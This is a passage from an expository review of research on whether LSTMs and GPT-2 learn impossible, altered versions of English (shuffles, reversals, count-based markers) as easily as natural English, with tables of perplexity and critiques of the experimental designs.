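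Only the repeated text involves counting. The shuffled vocabulary leaves English grammar unchanged and mainly tests how much a network can store. Mitchell and Bowers adapted this test from image recognition, where researchers had shown that networks can memorise randomly assigned labels.

None of the differences between the four scores was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network had no bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages. But they averaged over only four or five training runs (they give both numbers), and the scores varied a good deal between runs. Accuracy on the repeated text was six points lower than on English, but with standard errors this large, the gap would have had to be 12 or 13 points to be significant. The reversed text is better evidence for equal learning because its average is identical to that for English, though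 a true gap of about seven points in either direction would also fit the data.

Each altered sentence also starts as ordinary English and changes only at the marker. The network's training data therefore included a lot of normal grammar in every condition, including many subjects followed by their verbs in the usual order. This is very different from raising a child only on an impossible language.

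### How the network stored agreement

Mitchell and Bowers also asked whether the network had learned one general rule of agreement or many separate habits. For a given sentence they took the difference between the scores of the singular and plural verb:

D = score("barks" after "the dog") − score("bark" after "the dog")

They then calculated the gradient of D, which is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the network's two recurrent layers. Each number indicates how much D would change if that weight increased slightly. Two sentences that depend on the same weights in the same way have gradients pointing in the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures this:

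similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A value near 1 means that training on one sentence would also shift the other in the same direction, while a value near 0 means the other would stay unchanged.

In the network trained on ordinary English, similarity was typically about 0.35 between different verbs after the same opening words ("the dog barks", "the dog eats"). It was close to zero between entirely different sentences, such as "the dog barks" and "the man eats". The network evidently used different weights for agreement in different contexts and had no shared mechanism for it.

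The comparison between singular and plural sentences supports the same conclusion. If a network has learned a general rule, training it on a singular sentence should also improve its performance on plural ones. But in more than three quarters of the comparisons, adjusting the weights to favour a singular verb in one sentence also shifted the network towards singular verbs after plural subjects, where they are wrong.

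The network trained on reversed text showed the same pattern on ordinary sentences. But when Mitchell and Bowers compared an ordinary sentence with its own partly reversed version, the similarity was about 0.7. The network used much the same weights for natural and unnatural grammar, whereas Mitchell and Bowers argued that people use different brain regions for the two.

I put little weight on that last contrast. The 0.7 comes from pairs with the same subject and verb, while the lower figures come from pairs in which at least the verb differs, as Mitchell and Bowers acknowledge. A fairer baseline would keep the subject and verb and put ordinary English between them. The evidence about humans comes largely from the small 2003 brain-scanning study. The finding that the network lacked a unified rule of agreement is better supported, and it applies to ordinary English as much as to the altered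 texts.

### What one accuracy score leaves out

Mitchell and Bowers limited their conclusions to the LSTM they had tested. Chomsky and colleagues applied the result to ChatGPT, which uses a different type of network, the transformer. When a transformer predicts a word, it can draw directly on all the earlier words in its window, whereas an LSTM has to compress them into one running memory. The 2020 experiment could not show whether the two types share the same biases.

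"Equal facility" also suggests equal ease, but the experiment measured only the network's final performance. The network trained on 3.6 billion words, in forty passes through 90 million. After that much training, two learners can reach the same score even if one took ten times as long as the other. Detecting such a difference would require testing the network repeatedly during training.

The choice of task matters too. Agreement accuracy depends on one verb per sentence, so a network could predict reversed sentences much worse than normal ones overall and still pick the right verb form. Perplexity, by contrast, can hide trouble with a single rule. Bowers and Mitchell, who made the original claim, have since become more cautious. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), they say that models often learn "many" impossible languages as well as attested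 ones, which is much weaker than saying that they learn all of them equally well.

### A recurrent network beside GPT-2

Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained both types of network on the same languages, using an LSTM and GPT-2 small, a transformer from 2019 with 124 million weights. They used hardware borrowed from a classmate, so the experiment did not cost the millions of dollars that Manova had worried about.

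Each network learned ordinary English, English with every sentence reversed ("Phones using are workers the"), or English with a negation rule that depends on whether the number of words is odd or even. Under this rule, NOT goes at the front of "The horse has enjoyed the school", which has six words, and at the end of "The girl is given cats", which has five. Wang and Ma ran the comparison on 10,000 simple sentences generated by a program and on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might encounter before age 12.

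The table gives GPT-2's final loss on each altered language as a multiple of its loss on ordinary English. Loss is average surprisal, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

| Altered language | Simple sentences | BabyLM |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-even negation | 1.96 | 0.97 |
| Whole sentence reversed | 2.19 | 1.26 |

On the simple sentences, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.3 for English, 5.1 for the negation rule and 6.1 for reversal. The LSTM showed minimal differences between the three languages on both datasets. If both results hold up, Chomsky's behavioural claim is roughly right about recurrent networks but wrong about transformers, the models it was aimed at.

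In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Wang and Ma reported differences for GPT-2 at p < .001 and said that they "empirically falsify" Chomsky's criticism. The statistics can't support that claim, because they had trained each network only once on each language. The hundreds of data points in their significance tests were loss values recorded at successive steps of the same training runs. This is like weighing one apple and one pear 400 times each and concluding that pears are heavier. The test shows that these two runs differed, but not that new runs from different random starting values would differ in the same way. McCoy and colleagues found that starting values can make a very large difference. In a May revision, Wang and Ma acknowledge that a single run per condition "precludes formal statistical inference" and recommend at least five.

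The languages also have problems. The negation rule adds a word that the control language lacks, so the two differ in more than the rule under test. BabyLM's sentences are longer, so the added word is also a small share of the tokens over which the loss is averaged. The ratio of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-2 learned to tell odd from even.

Wang and Ma say that reversing a sentence makes the rewrite rules of English disappear, but the rules survive in mirror image. Reversed English puts the verb after its object, as Japanese does, and keeps every constituent in one piece. Kallini and colleagues grant that fully reversed English may seem syntactically plausible. So the one altered language that was clearly harder for GPT-2 to learn on BabyLM is also the one with the weaker case for being impossible.

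The remaining evidence suggests that the two types of network differ, and the LSTM result at least agrees with Mitchell and Bowers. Better evidence about GPT-2 already existed, because Kallini and colleagues had trained five models on each of their altered languages two years earlier.

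## GPT-2 trained on altered versions of English

Most later studies follow the method of Kallini and colleagues, whose paper, according to Quanta Magazine, won a best paper prize at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They made twelve impossible languages from one collection of English text, trained new copies of GPT-2 small on each, and compared them throughout training with copies trained on control languages. GPT-2 did best on the controls, but some of the altered languages were much harder for it than others, and several were barely harder than English. Researchers have since run many experiments to explain these differences.

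### Three families of altered English

GPT-2 reads tokens, so most of the alterations move tokens rather than whole words. It splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." has nine tokens, counting the full stop. The table shows that sentence in each kind of language, where # stands for a marker in the reversal family and S for a marker that means "singular".

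| Language | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Shuffles:** control | Leave the sentence alone | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | Use a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | Use one random order for all sentences of the same length | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| Local shuffle | Reorder tokens within small windows, here of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
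| Even-odd | Put tokens 0, 2, 4 and so on first, then 1, 3, 5 and so on | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| **Reversals:** control | Insert # at a random point | He cleans his very messy books # he lf . |
| Partial reversal | Also reverse everything after # | He cleans his very messy books # . lf he |
| Full reversal | Also reverse the whole sentence | . lf he # books messy very his cleans He |
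| **Number markers:** control | Replace the verb's ending with S, right after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
| Moved four tokens | Put S four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Moved four words | Put S four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

Kallini and colleagues made three versions of the fixed shuffle, each with its own random orders, and three of the local shuffle, with windows of three, five and ten tokens, bringing the total to twelve.

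Only the random shuffle is irreversible. Although some real languages have very free word order, Kallini and colleagues argue that such freedom would be unlikely to ignore clause boundaries in a language whose words otherwise look like those of English. A reader who knew the rules could undo the fixed shuffle, but the rules are arbitrary and differ for every sentence length. Kallini and colleagues suspect that people would find the fixed shuffle even less feasible than random order.

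The languages with number markers are the closest to the rules that Moro taught to adults. English marks a singular subject with an ending on the verb. The control keeps a marker in that place and adds the marker P for plural subjects. The other two languages put the marker at a fixed distance from the verb, so a learner has to count. Counting words is harder for GPT-2 than counting tokens, because it has to group tokens such as "books", "he" and "lf" into one word.

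Every model started from random weights and was trained on only one language, made from the BabyLM text that Wang and Ma later used as well. The shuffles and reversals each had about 9.7 million training sentences. The marker languages had about 8.4 million, because Kallini and colleagues dropped any sentence in which a verb came too close to the end for its marker to move four places. They dropped the same sentences from the marker control, so that the three marker languages differed only in the rule. For the shuffles, they made sure that every sentence length in the test set also occurred in training, so that the models wouldn't be tested on fixed shuffles they had never been trained on.

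Kallini and colleagues trained five models on each language from different random starting values, which took about 1,800 hours of computing. Each model trained for 3,000 steps, or ten to twelve passes through the text, and was tested on 10,000 new sentences at many points during training. They could therefore see how quickly each model learned as well as how well it performed at the end. Mitchell and Bowers's final accuracy score could not show the speed of learning. Kallini and colleagues also released the models saved at every hundredth step, and other researchers have since reused them.

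### The ranking by perplexity

The models' perplexities diverged clearly after about 500 training steps. Among the shuffles, the random one had the highest perplexity, followed by the three fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles. Local shuffles with larger windows had higher perplexity. The even-odd order and the local shuffle with windows of three came closest to English. Both reversals were much closer to their control, and partial reversal did slightly better than full reversal. The marker languages differed very little.

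Kallini and colleagues plotted these results as curves. The numbers below come from *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran GPT-2 on most of the same languages, mainly to compare it with larger models, where most of the perplexity gaps shrink. The last column converts each gap into extra surprisal per token.

| Language | Perplexity | Compared with control | Extra bits per token |
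|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle control | 23.24 | | |
| Even-odd | 30.28 | +30% | 0.38 |
| Fixed shuffle | 36.79 | +58% | 0.66 |
| Random shuffle | 42.73 | +84% | 0.88 |
| Reversal control | 21.00 | | |
| Full reversal | 21.24 | +1% | 0.02 |
| Partial reversal | 23.08 | +10% | 0.14 |
| Marker control | 24.26 | | |
| Marker moved four tokens | 26.22 | +8% | 0.11 |
| Marker moved four words | 32.14 | +32% | 0.41 |

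The two studies rank the shuffles in the same order of difficulty but disagree about the reversals and markers. In Jia and colleagues' runs, GPT-2 did better on full reversal than on partial reversal, and moving the marker four words hurt it about as much as the even-odd shuffle did. In Wang and Ma's single run, the gap between whole-sentence reversal and English was far larger than in either study. How much harder the reversals and markers are than English evidently depends on details of training.

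The top of the ranking is also its least informative part. There are 362,880 ways to arrange nine different tokens, so picking one at random can add up to 18.5 bits to a sentence, or about 2 bits per token, that no learner could predict. The fixed shuffle is a proper test because it adds no such randomness. GPT-2 did learn something about the fixed shuffles, since each model trained on one had lower perplexity on its own shuffle than on the other two. Part of this may have been easy, because a few sentence lengths are very common in the text and words with similar functions would often have landed in the same positions.

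*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* calls the ranking arbitrary because Kallini and colleagues offer no theory of why one altered language should be more impossible than another. This criticism seems right, especially since Kallini and colleagues suspect that the fixed shuffle is worse for people than the random one, while perplexity is higher for the random one. But the comparison between each altered language and its control does not depend on any ranking.

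### Surprisal at the marker

Perplexity can hide a model's difficulty with a single token, so Kallini and colleagues also ran two tests on the markers, using 10,000 sentences that contained them.

The first measured the average surprisal of the marker in its correct place, which in the control language is right after the verb, as in "He clean S". The second test compared this with the surprisal of the next word, "his", if it came straight after "clean" with the marker left out:

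difference = surprisal("his" | He clean) − surprisal(S | He clean)

If a model gives the marker a probability of 1/2 at that point and "his" a probability of 1/64, the surprisals are 1 and 6 bits, a difference of 5 bits. A large difference means the model has learned that a marker belongs there and that an ordinary word does not. In the other two languages, the same comparison is made four tokens later in one and four words later in the other.

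The control model had the lowest marker surprisal and the largest surprisal difference throughout training. The model that counted tokens generally came second, and the model that counted words came last. All three learned to expect markers in roughly the right places, so GPT-2 can acquire a count-based rule, although it acquires the English-like rule better.

It is less clear why. In the control language the marker comes immediately after the verb, while in the others at least four tokens come between them. GPT-2 might have had trouble with the counting or with the distance, and comparing these languages cannot distinguish the two explanations. Hunter raises a more basic objection, that the control's rule does not refer to constituents either.

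### Swapping activations between sentences

The third experiment examined the models' internal computations. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can find out which activations carry a particular piece of information by copying them from one sentence into another.

Kallini and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in number, such as "the dog chase" and "the dogs chase", and that stop just before the number marker. They ran the model on both, then reran it on the singular opening, replacing the activations at one layer and one token with those from the plural opening. If the model now gave the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one, those activations encoded the subject's number. They repeated this for each layer and token, over many pairs, and recorded how often the swap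 changed which marker the model preferred.

In all three marker languages, swapping the activations at the subject ("dog") changed the model's answer up to about the third layer. In later layers, swapping them at the last token before the marker changed it instead. The model evidently stores the subject's number at the subject, then moves it to that last token partway through its layers. In the control language, the swaps worked nearly 100% of the time by about training step 1,500. The other two languages took longer to reach that rate.

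GPT-2 handled count-based rules by much the same route as natural ones. Kallini and colleagues called this a "human-like" solution to non-human grammar in the first version of their paper, but "natural" and "modular" in the published version. The change was wise, since the experiment involved no people. The solution may even be unlike the human one, because Tettamanti and Moro reported from brain scans that count-based rules engaged different regions from natural ones.

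The experiment also doesn't test how GPT-2 counts to four, which is the unnatural part of the rule. All three languages have subject agreement, a normal feature of English, but only the altered ones require counting. Swapping a singular subject for a plural one doesn't change the count, so the result only shows how GPT-2 keeps track of whether the subject is singular or plural.

### Checks, and how much GPT-2 struggled

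GPT-2 normally receives a positional encoding with each token, a signal that gives the token's position in the text. This might make counting artificially easy, so Kallini and colleagues trained a second set of models without it. These models could infer order only from the fact that each token has access to earlier tokens but not later ones. The main findings of all three experiments still held. The ranking also held when they changed the warm-up, the early phase of training in which the size of each adjustment grows gradually.

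In a fourth test, Kallini and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a group of words was a noun phrase, a verb phrase or one of three other kinds of constituent. They expected models trained on the controls to do better, because the altered rules ignore constituents. In the standard models the differences were tiny and unstable. Among models without positional encodings, only those trained on partial reversal did clearly worse, and only for the first 2,000 steps.

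Kallini and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 "struggles" with impossible languages. The word fits the shuffles but is strong for the reversals and markers. Bowers and Mitchell point out that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, including one based on their own partial reversal, and they argue that the hard ones are "simply more complex (or random)". Kallini and Potts later suggested that learning is a matter of degree, for people as well as for models, so a single line between learned and unlearned languages would be artificial. If so, both sides describe the same results and disagree about how large a gap should count. On this evidence, the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility" is false for GPT-2 small. But the evidence comes from one type of model and one language, and Ziv and colleagues got much less clear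 results when they added eight more languages.

### Why shuffling hurts and reversing does not

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's bias has to do with information locality. In English, words that predict each other, such as "will" and "bark", are often neighbours. Here is an eight-token sentence, its even-odd version and its full reversal:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
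| English | The | dog | in | the | corner | will | bark | . |
| Even-odd | The | in | corner | bark | dog | the | will | . |
| Full reversal | . | bark | will | corner | the | in | dog | The |

In the even-odd version, "The" is at position 0 and "dog" is at position 4, so they are four places apart. "Will" and "bark" are three apart. Tokens that were neighbours in the original all end up three or four places apart, and this distance grows with sentence length. In a 40-token sentence, it would be 19 or 20. Full reversal, by contrast, keeps all the original neighbours next to each other.

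Reversing a sentence does not change its total surprisal for a perfect predictor, even though "bark" now comes before "will". Suppose that "will" has a probability of 1/4 and "bark" has a probability of 1/8 after it. The total is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. If "bark" has a probability of 1/16 on its own, then "will" must have a probability of 1/2 given "bark", and the total is 4 + 1 = 5 bits. The same is true of every reversible shuffle, so an ideal learner would do equally well on all of them. Locality matters only because real learners find nearby clues easier to use.

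Distance between old neighbours only partly explains how hard an order is for GPT-2 to learn. A fixed shuffle of 40 tokens puts two old neighbours about 14 places apart on average, compared with 19 or 20 in the even-odd order, yet the fixed shuffle is harder for GPT-2. In the even-odd order, words that used to be two apart, such as "in" and "corner", become neighbours, so the previous token still helps predict the next one. A better measure would capture how much the last few tokens help a learner predict the next one.

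### Measuring how much the nearest words help

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, proposed such a measure, the *m*-local entropy. It is the average uncertainty about the next token for a reader who remembers only the *m* − 1 tokens before it:

H_m = − Σ_c P(c) Σ_y P(y | c) log P(y | c)

Here c runs over all possible groups of *m* − 1 tokens and y over all possible next tokens. With *m* = 4, the reader remembers three tokens. A text can have a high local entropy even if it is highly predictable to someone who remembers all of it.

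One study altered about 200,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, using methods adapted from Kallini and colleagues. The alterations were reversible and kept every sentence the same length, so they changed the local entropy but not the score that an ideal learner could reach.

| Text | 4-local entropy |
|---|---|
| English | 2.92 |
| Full reversal | 2.98 |
| Local shuffle, windows of three | 3.68 |
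| Even-odd | 3.76 |
| Local shuffle, windows of seven | 4.03 |
| Fixed shuffle | 4.60 |

This is close to the order of difficulty for GPT-2. Someya and colleagues then trained an LSTM and a small transformer on 124 versions of the text, with five runs of each. In both types of network, local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in final loss between versions. Each model trained until it stopped improving on new sentences, so the differences in loss weren't just the result of stopping too early.

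The LSTM result helps explain why Mitchell and Bowers found no differences in 2020. Their clearest test reversed part of each sentence, which hardly changes local entropy. An LSTM can treat reversed English much like ordinary English and still do badly on shuffled English, so whether it "distinguishes the possible from the impossible" depends on which impossible language researchers test. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) also concludes that irregular word order makes a language harder for models to learn, while reversal has little effect. It also reports that features of a language's vocabulary and the length of its sentences predict how much harder the language is to learn after reordering.

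This correlation could still have another cause, because the texts with the highest local entropy also have the most arbitrary rules. To move away from altered English, Someya and colleagues randomly generated 225 small artificial languages and compared each model's loss with the lowest loss possible for that language. Higher local entropy again went with worse learning, but less reliably. Within groups of similar languages, the correlations ran from 0.29 to 0.86 for the transformer and from 0.12 to 0.70 for the LSTM. A correlation of 0.12 explains about 1% of the variation. Local entropy is clearly part of what makes a language hard for these networks, but it leaves much unexplained for the artificial languages, and Someya and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism.

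### Distance or complexity

Bowers and Mitchell's explanation, that the hard languages are more complex, fits the fixed shuffle well. The shuffle has a separate rule for every sentence length, so a model sees each rule in only a fraction of its training text. The explanation does not fit the even-odd order, which has one short rule for all sentences and still raised GPT-2's perplexity by 30% in Jia and colleagues' runs. Locality explains the even-odd result better.

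Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, although they were not studying impossible languages. They wanted to know why models that fill in the words of a text in any order learn more slowly than models that go from left to right. One possible reason is that there are so many orders to learn, and another is that the model often has to predict a word without its neighbours. To separate these explanations, they trained one model from left to right, one in a single random order that never changed, and one in a new random order each time. If the number of orders were the problem, the unchanging order should have been much easier to learn than the changing ones.

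After a million training steps on 128-token sequences, the models with one random order and with many performed about equally well, and the left-to-right model did far better than both. Predicting words in a fixed random order amounts to learning a single shuffle rule, but it was still hard, so most of the difficulty must come from losing nearby words as context.

### Rebuilding English from altered text

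In *Language Re-generation* (July 2026), Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues took the models that Kallini and colleagues had released and trained them further to turn altered sentences back into English. If locality is what matters, sentences should be harder to restore the more an alteration separates related words.

Mohammadi and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 pairs of altered and original sentences, either from transcripts of British speech or from books, where the sentences are three to four times as long. They counted how often a model restored the original sentence exactly. They also scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many of the sentence's grammatical links it got right, such as "dog" being the subject of "barks".

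| Alteration | Exact, speech | Exact, books | Links, speech | Links, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 29% | 52% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Shuffle within windows of three | 17% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random shuffle of the whole sentence | 23% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Partial reversal was the easiest alteration to undo. Longer sentences were easier to restore when the alteration left some local order intact, perhaps because they gave more context, but recovery from the full shuffle dropped sharply as sentences got longer. On books, the model trained on full shuffles wrote fluent English that mostly did not match the original sentence. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that locality governs how hard it is to restore a sentence as well as how hard it is to learn the language.

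The design doesn't isolate locality as well as this suggests, because a full random shuffle loses information. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" can produce the same shuffled sentence, and no system could reliably tell which was the original. The number of possible originals grows very quickly with sentence length, which could explain the collapse without locality. The shuffles within windows also seem to be random, since the published examples reorder the first three tokens differently from one sentence to the next. That would limit exact recovery there too.

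Mohammadi and colleagues chose these models because they had not seen ordinary English, which could have made the task easier. But every sentence in partly reversed text is ordinary English up to the marker, so the model trained on it had seen a great deal of ordinary English and had an advantage. On the short sentences, shuffling within windows gave fewer exact recoveries than shuffling the whole sentence, the opposite of what locality predicts, although it did slightly better on grammatical links.

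When GPT-2 restored the speech sentences after their words had been shuffled within windows, related words were an average of 2.28 places apart, compared with 2.49 in the originals. Mohammadi and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the model toward links shorter than natural ones. The difference is about 8%, and it disappeared on the longer sentences from books.

### A language with no local clues

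The most controlled test of locality uses artificial languages instead of English. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built languages in which the nearest symbols carry no information about the next one.

The sequences use six letters, a to f, arranged in a circle. The letters come in groups of three, and each group follows a fixed pattern of steps around the circle. In one pattern, each letter is one step after the last, as in "cde" and "fab". In another, each letter is two steps after the last, as in "bdf" and "eac". A reader who knows the pattern can predict the last two letters of a group with certainty from the first.

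The control language writes the patterns one after the other, as in "cdefab" and then "bdfeac". The test language takes a letter from each in turn, giving "cbddeffeaabc". The previous letter is then no help because it belongs to the other pattern, so a reader has to look two places back. The distance to the useful letter equals the number of patterns, which McInnerney and colleagues varied from two to nine. In both languages only the first letter of each pattern is unpredictable, so a perfect predictor would need about 0.86 bits per letter.

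GPT-2 small got within 1% of this on every language, however far back the useful letters were. It improved quickly on the control languages, but on the test languages its predictions were no better than guessing for a while, and this delay generally grew with the distance. So lack of locality slowed GPT-2's learning but didn't lower its final level. Kallini and colleagues had found gaps in both speed and final level, and Someya and colleagues, who measured only the final level, had found gaps there too. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that English might differ because short-range links are much more common in it than long-range ones, which gives a model less practice with the long ones. Another relevant difference is that a language with six letters has so few patterns that a model can see each of them thousands of times, which is never true of English. Besides lacking locality, the test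 languages differ from their controls in having links between letters that cross each other.

This bias is odd in a transformer, which doesn't forget earlier words as people do. Positional encodings don't seem to be the cause, since the models that Kallini and colleagues trained without them had trouble with the same languages. McInnerney and colleagues suspect that the cause is prediction from left to right. When they trained DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides, it learned the test languages about as quickly as the controls. But DeBERTa also handles positions differently from GPT-2, which could explain some of the result. If McInnerney and colleagues are right, GPT-2 and people might share a preference for locality because both process language one word after another. Kallini and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024.

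This would be a real similarity, but it is only a bias against scattering words, and linguists and modellers have mainly argued about other kinds of rules. Nobody doubts that shuffled English is impossible. The rule that Moro taught, "put 'no' after the third word", keeps almost every word next to its original neighbours, and so does reversing a sentence. A learner biased only towards locality would have little trouble with either.

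## Counting compared with phrase structure: the missing control

Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned to expect a number marker directly after the verb, as in their control language, better than one four words after the verb. They concluded that GPT-2 disprefers rules that involve counting. Hunter argues in *Computational Linguistics* (June 2025) that this comparison can't show such a preference, because the marker in the count-based language is also farther from the verb.

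Linguists have observed that when two linked words stand apart in a natural language, their positions depend on constituents and not on the number of words between them. They have never claimed that count-based rules are rare compared with rules about neighbouring words. Testing whether GPT-2 shares this asymmetry therefore requires a distant marker in both of the languages being compared.

### What the two languages share

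One could reply that the control is close to English, and that English verb endings do depend on constituents. Hunter agrees with the second point. A finite clause has either an ending such as "-s" or an auxiliary such as "will", but not both, so "He cleans" and "He will clean" are fine but "He will cleans" is not. In a question, the ending moves to the front and attaches to a form of "do", as in "Does he clean?" The ending thus depends on three positions: the start of a question, the place where "will" stands in a statement, and the end of the verb. Other words can come between the last two, as in "He without doubt cleans his very messy bookshelf", so they are not a fixed number of words apart.

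However, Kallini and colleagues made both languages from the same English sentences, so the count-based language has just as much structure-based agreement and question formation as the control. It differs only by an extra step that moves the marker four words to the right. The control has no rule in place of that step, and any additional rule might have made GPT-2 do worse.

### Two better comparisons

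Hunter proposes two ways to supply the missing counterpart. The first keeps the count-based language and adds one that puts the marker at the end of the constituent that combines directly with the verb, usually its object. "He cleans the bookshelf with glee" becomes "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" in the new language, whereas the count-based language puts the S after "glee". The table shows which word the marker follows in each language for Hunter's four example sentences.

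| Ordinary English | Word before S, four words after the verb | Word before S, at the end of the object |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans his very messy bookshelf | bookshelf | bookshelf |
| He cleans the bookshelf with glee | glee | bookshelf |
| He cleans it with a big red broom | big | it |
| He cleans the bookshelf that is messy | is | messy |

Under the structure-based rule, the marker comes four, two, one and five words after the verb in these sentences. A learner can place it only by working out where the object ends.

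To generate such a language, a researcher has to decide what combines directly with each verb. Linguists dispute some cases, such as how to divide "look up the number" and whether "well" in "behave well" occupies the same position as an object. Many sentences have no such constituent, so the researcher would have to leave them out.

Hunter also has a more theoretical worry, that the new language may need only one rule. In the count-based language, a learner has to use structure to get from the auxiliary position to the verb, then count from the verb to the marker. The new language also seems to need two steps, both structural, but a theory of grammar might allow a single rule that leads straight from the auxiliary position to the end of the object. The comparison would then set one rule against two, the same flaw as in the original comparison. Whether two structural steps always reduce to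 one depends on which dependencies a grammar can contain, and linguists have not settled that.

The second proposal keeps the original control and changes the count-based rule it is compared with. The marker now goes four words after the auxiliary position, which is where "will" would stand. In "He always cleans", the auxiliary position is directly after "He", because the version with an auxiliary is "He will always clean".

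| Ordinary English | Word before S, four words after the auxiliary position | Word before S, directly after the verb |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans his messy bookshelf | bookshelf | clean |
| He always cleans his messy bookshelf | messy | clean |
| He without doubt cleans it | it | clean |
| He cleans it with a broom | a | clean |

This version is easier to produce, since finding the auxiliary position is less controversial than finding what combines with the verb. But the word just before the marker is always a verb in the structure-based language, while in the count-based one it can be a noun, an adjective, a pronoun or an article. The structure-based pattern may be easier to predict for that reason alone, and Hunter notes that the original comparison has the same flaw. Structure-based rules don't generally have this advantage. In Hunter's first proposal, the marker follows a noun, a pronoun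 or an adjective. The advantage arises here because the English rule for verb endings is unusual, and linguists disagree about whether it belongs to syntax or to word formation.

The first proposal looks like the better test for a transformer. In the second, the marker is still next to the verb in one language but not in the other, so GPT-2's bias toward nearby cues would favour the structure-based language whether or not the model represents constituents.

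### Nobody seems to have run either comparison

Kallini and Potts responded in December 2025 and did not dispute the objection. They described Hunter's pairs as "new candidate" cases for their programme of repeated testing and asked which kinds of language model could capture the asymmetry. A year later, there still appears to be no published experiment on either pair.

Several studies have reused the language that places the marker four words after the verb, but none added the missing control. Ziv and colleagues again compared it with a language that places the marker directly after the verb. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with unaltered text, which contains no separate marker. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* accepts Hunter's criticism and adds, as Hunter does, that the criticism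 leaves the main question open.

*Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking* (2026) comes closest to carrying out half of the first proposal. In many languages, a subject or object takes a marker only if it has certain properties, such as referring to a person. The study trained models on 18 rules of this kind, with the marker always at the edge of a noun phrase, and then tested whether the models preferred "The doctor helped the boy P" to a version with the marker one or two tokens out of place, such as "The doctor helped the P boy". Accuracy was close to 100% for all 18 rules, although the models varied widely in how well they learned which phrases should be marked.

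So language models can learn to put a marker at the edge of a constituent. The test is fairly easy, however, because a model could reject "the P boy" just by learning that markers don't follow "the". Without a count-based version, we also can't tell whether counting would have been harder for the models to learn.

### Which rule a model picks when both fit

In "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", the counting rule and the structural rule in Hunter's first comparison put the marker in the same place, because the object is four words long. A model trained only on such sentences would have to learn one rule or the other without evidence favoring either, much as a child does with English questions. Nobody seems to have tried this with the markers, but researchers have run equivalent tests on questions and verb agreement. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues found that most of their networks learned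 the rule based on word order. Those networks were trained on small sets of artificial sentences, while newer studies use transformers and, in some cases, ordinary text.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, built training texts of 10 to 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by age five, and took about three quarters of the words from transcribed speech. They removed the sentences that directly show which auxiliary moves. Then they measured how often models gave lower perplexity to questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" than to versions that front the wrong auxiliary, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

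| Words of training text | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7% | 53.4% | 60.7% |
| 30 million | 54.7% | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| 50 million | 53.8% | 45.8% | 56.9% |

A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four, using counts of short word sequences. It cannot represent constituents, yet it did slightly better than the transformers, so the transformers' small margin over chance is not evidence of a structure-based rule. A model that had firmly adopted "move the first auxiliary" should have scored far below 50%, so the transformers hadn't clearly adopted that rule either. Restoring the deleted sentences, about 0.2% of the text, made almost no difference. Children apply the structure-based rule consistently from about four and a half.

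The transformers did better on some other constraints. English speakers accept "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", and on such contrasts the transformers scored 68% to 72%, against 58% to 61% for the 5-gram models. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached 78.7% on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the benchmark. But the training text for these two models was not filtered, so we can infer little from their scores about which sentences they would favor without direct evidence.

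Yang and colleagues also tried to give a small transformer a more suitable bias by training it first on nested brackets, guiding its attention with parsed sentences, or making it attend mainly to recent words early in training. These changes improved its grammar in general but did not reliably help with the constructions in the benchmark.

Results for verb agreement are similar. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with its subject, "dogs", although "donkey" is nearer. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed sentences with embedded clauses or a noun between subject and verb from English Wikipedia. They trained GPT-2 small on the rest in two stages, and it chose the correct verb 56% of the time. The score rose to 61.5% when half of the first-stage text was sentences that distinguish agreement with the subject from agreement with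 the nearest noun.

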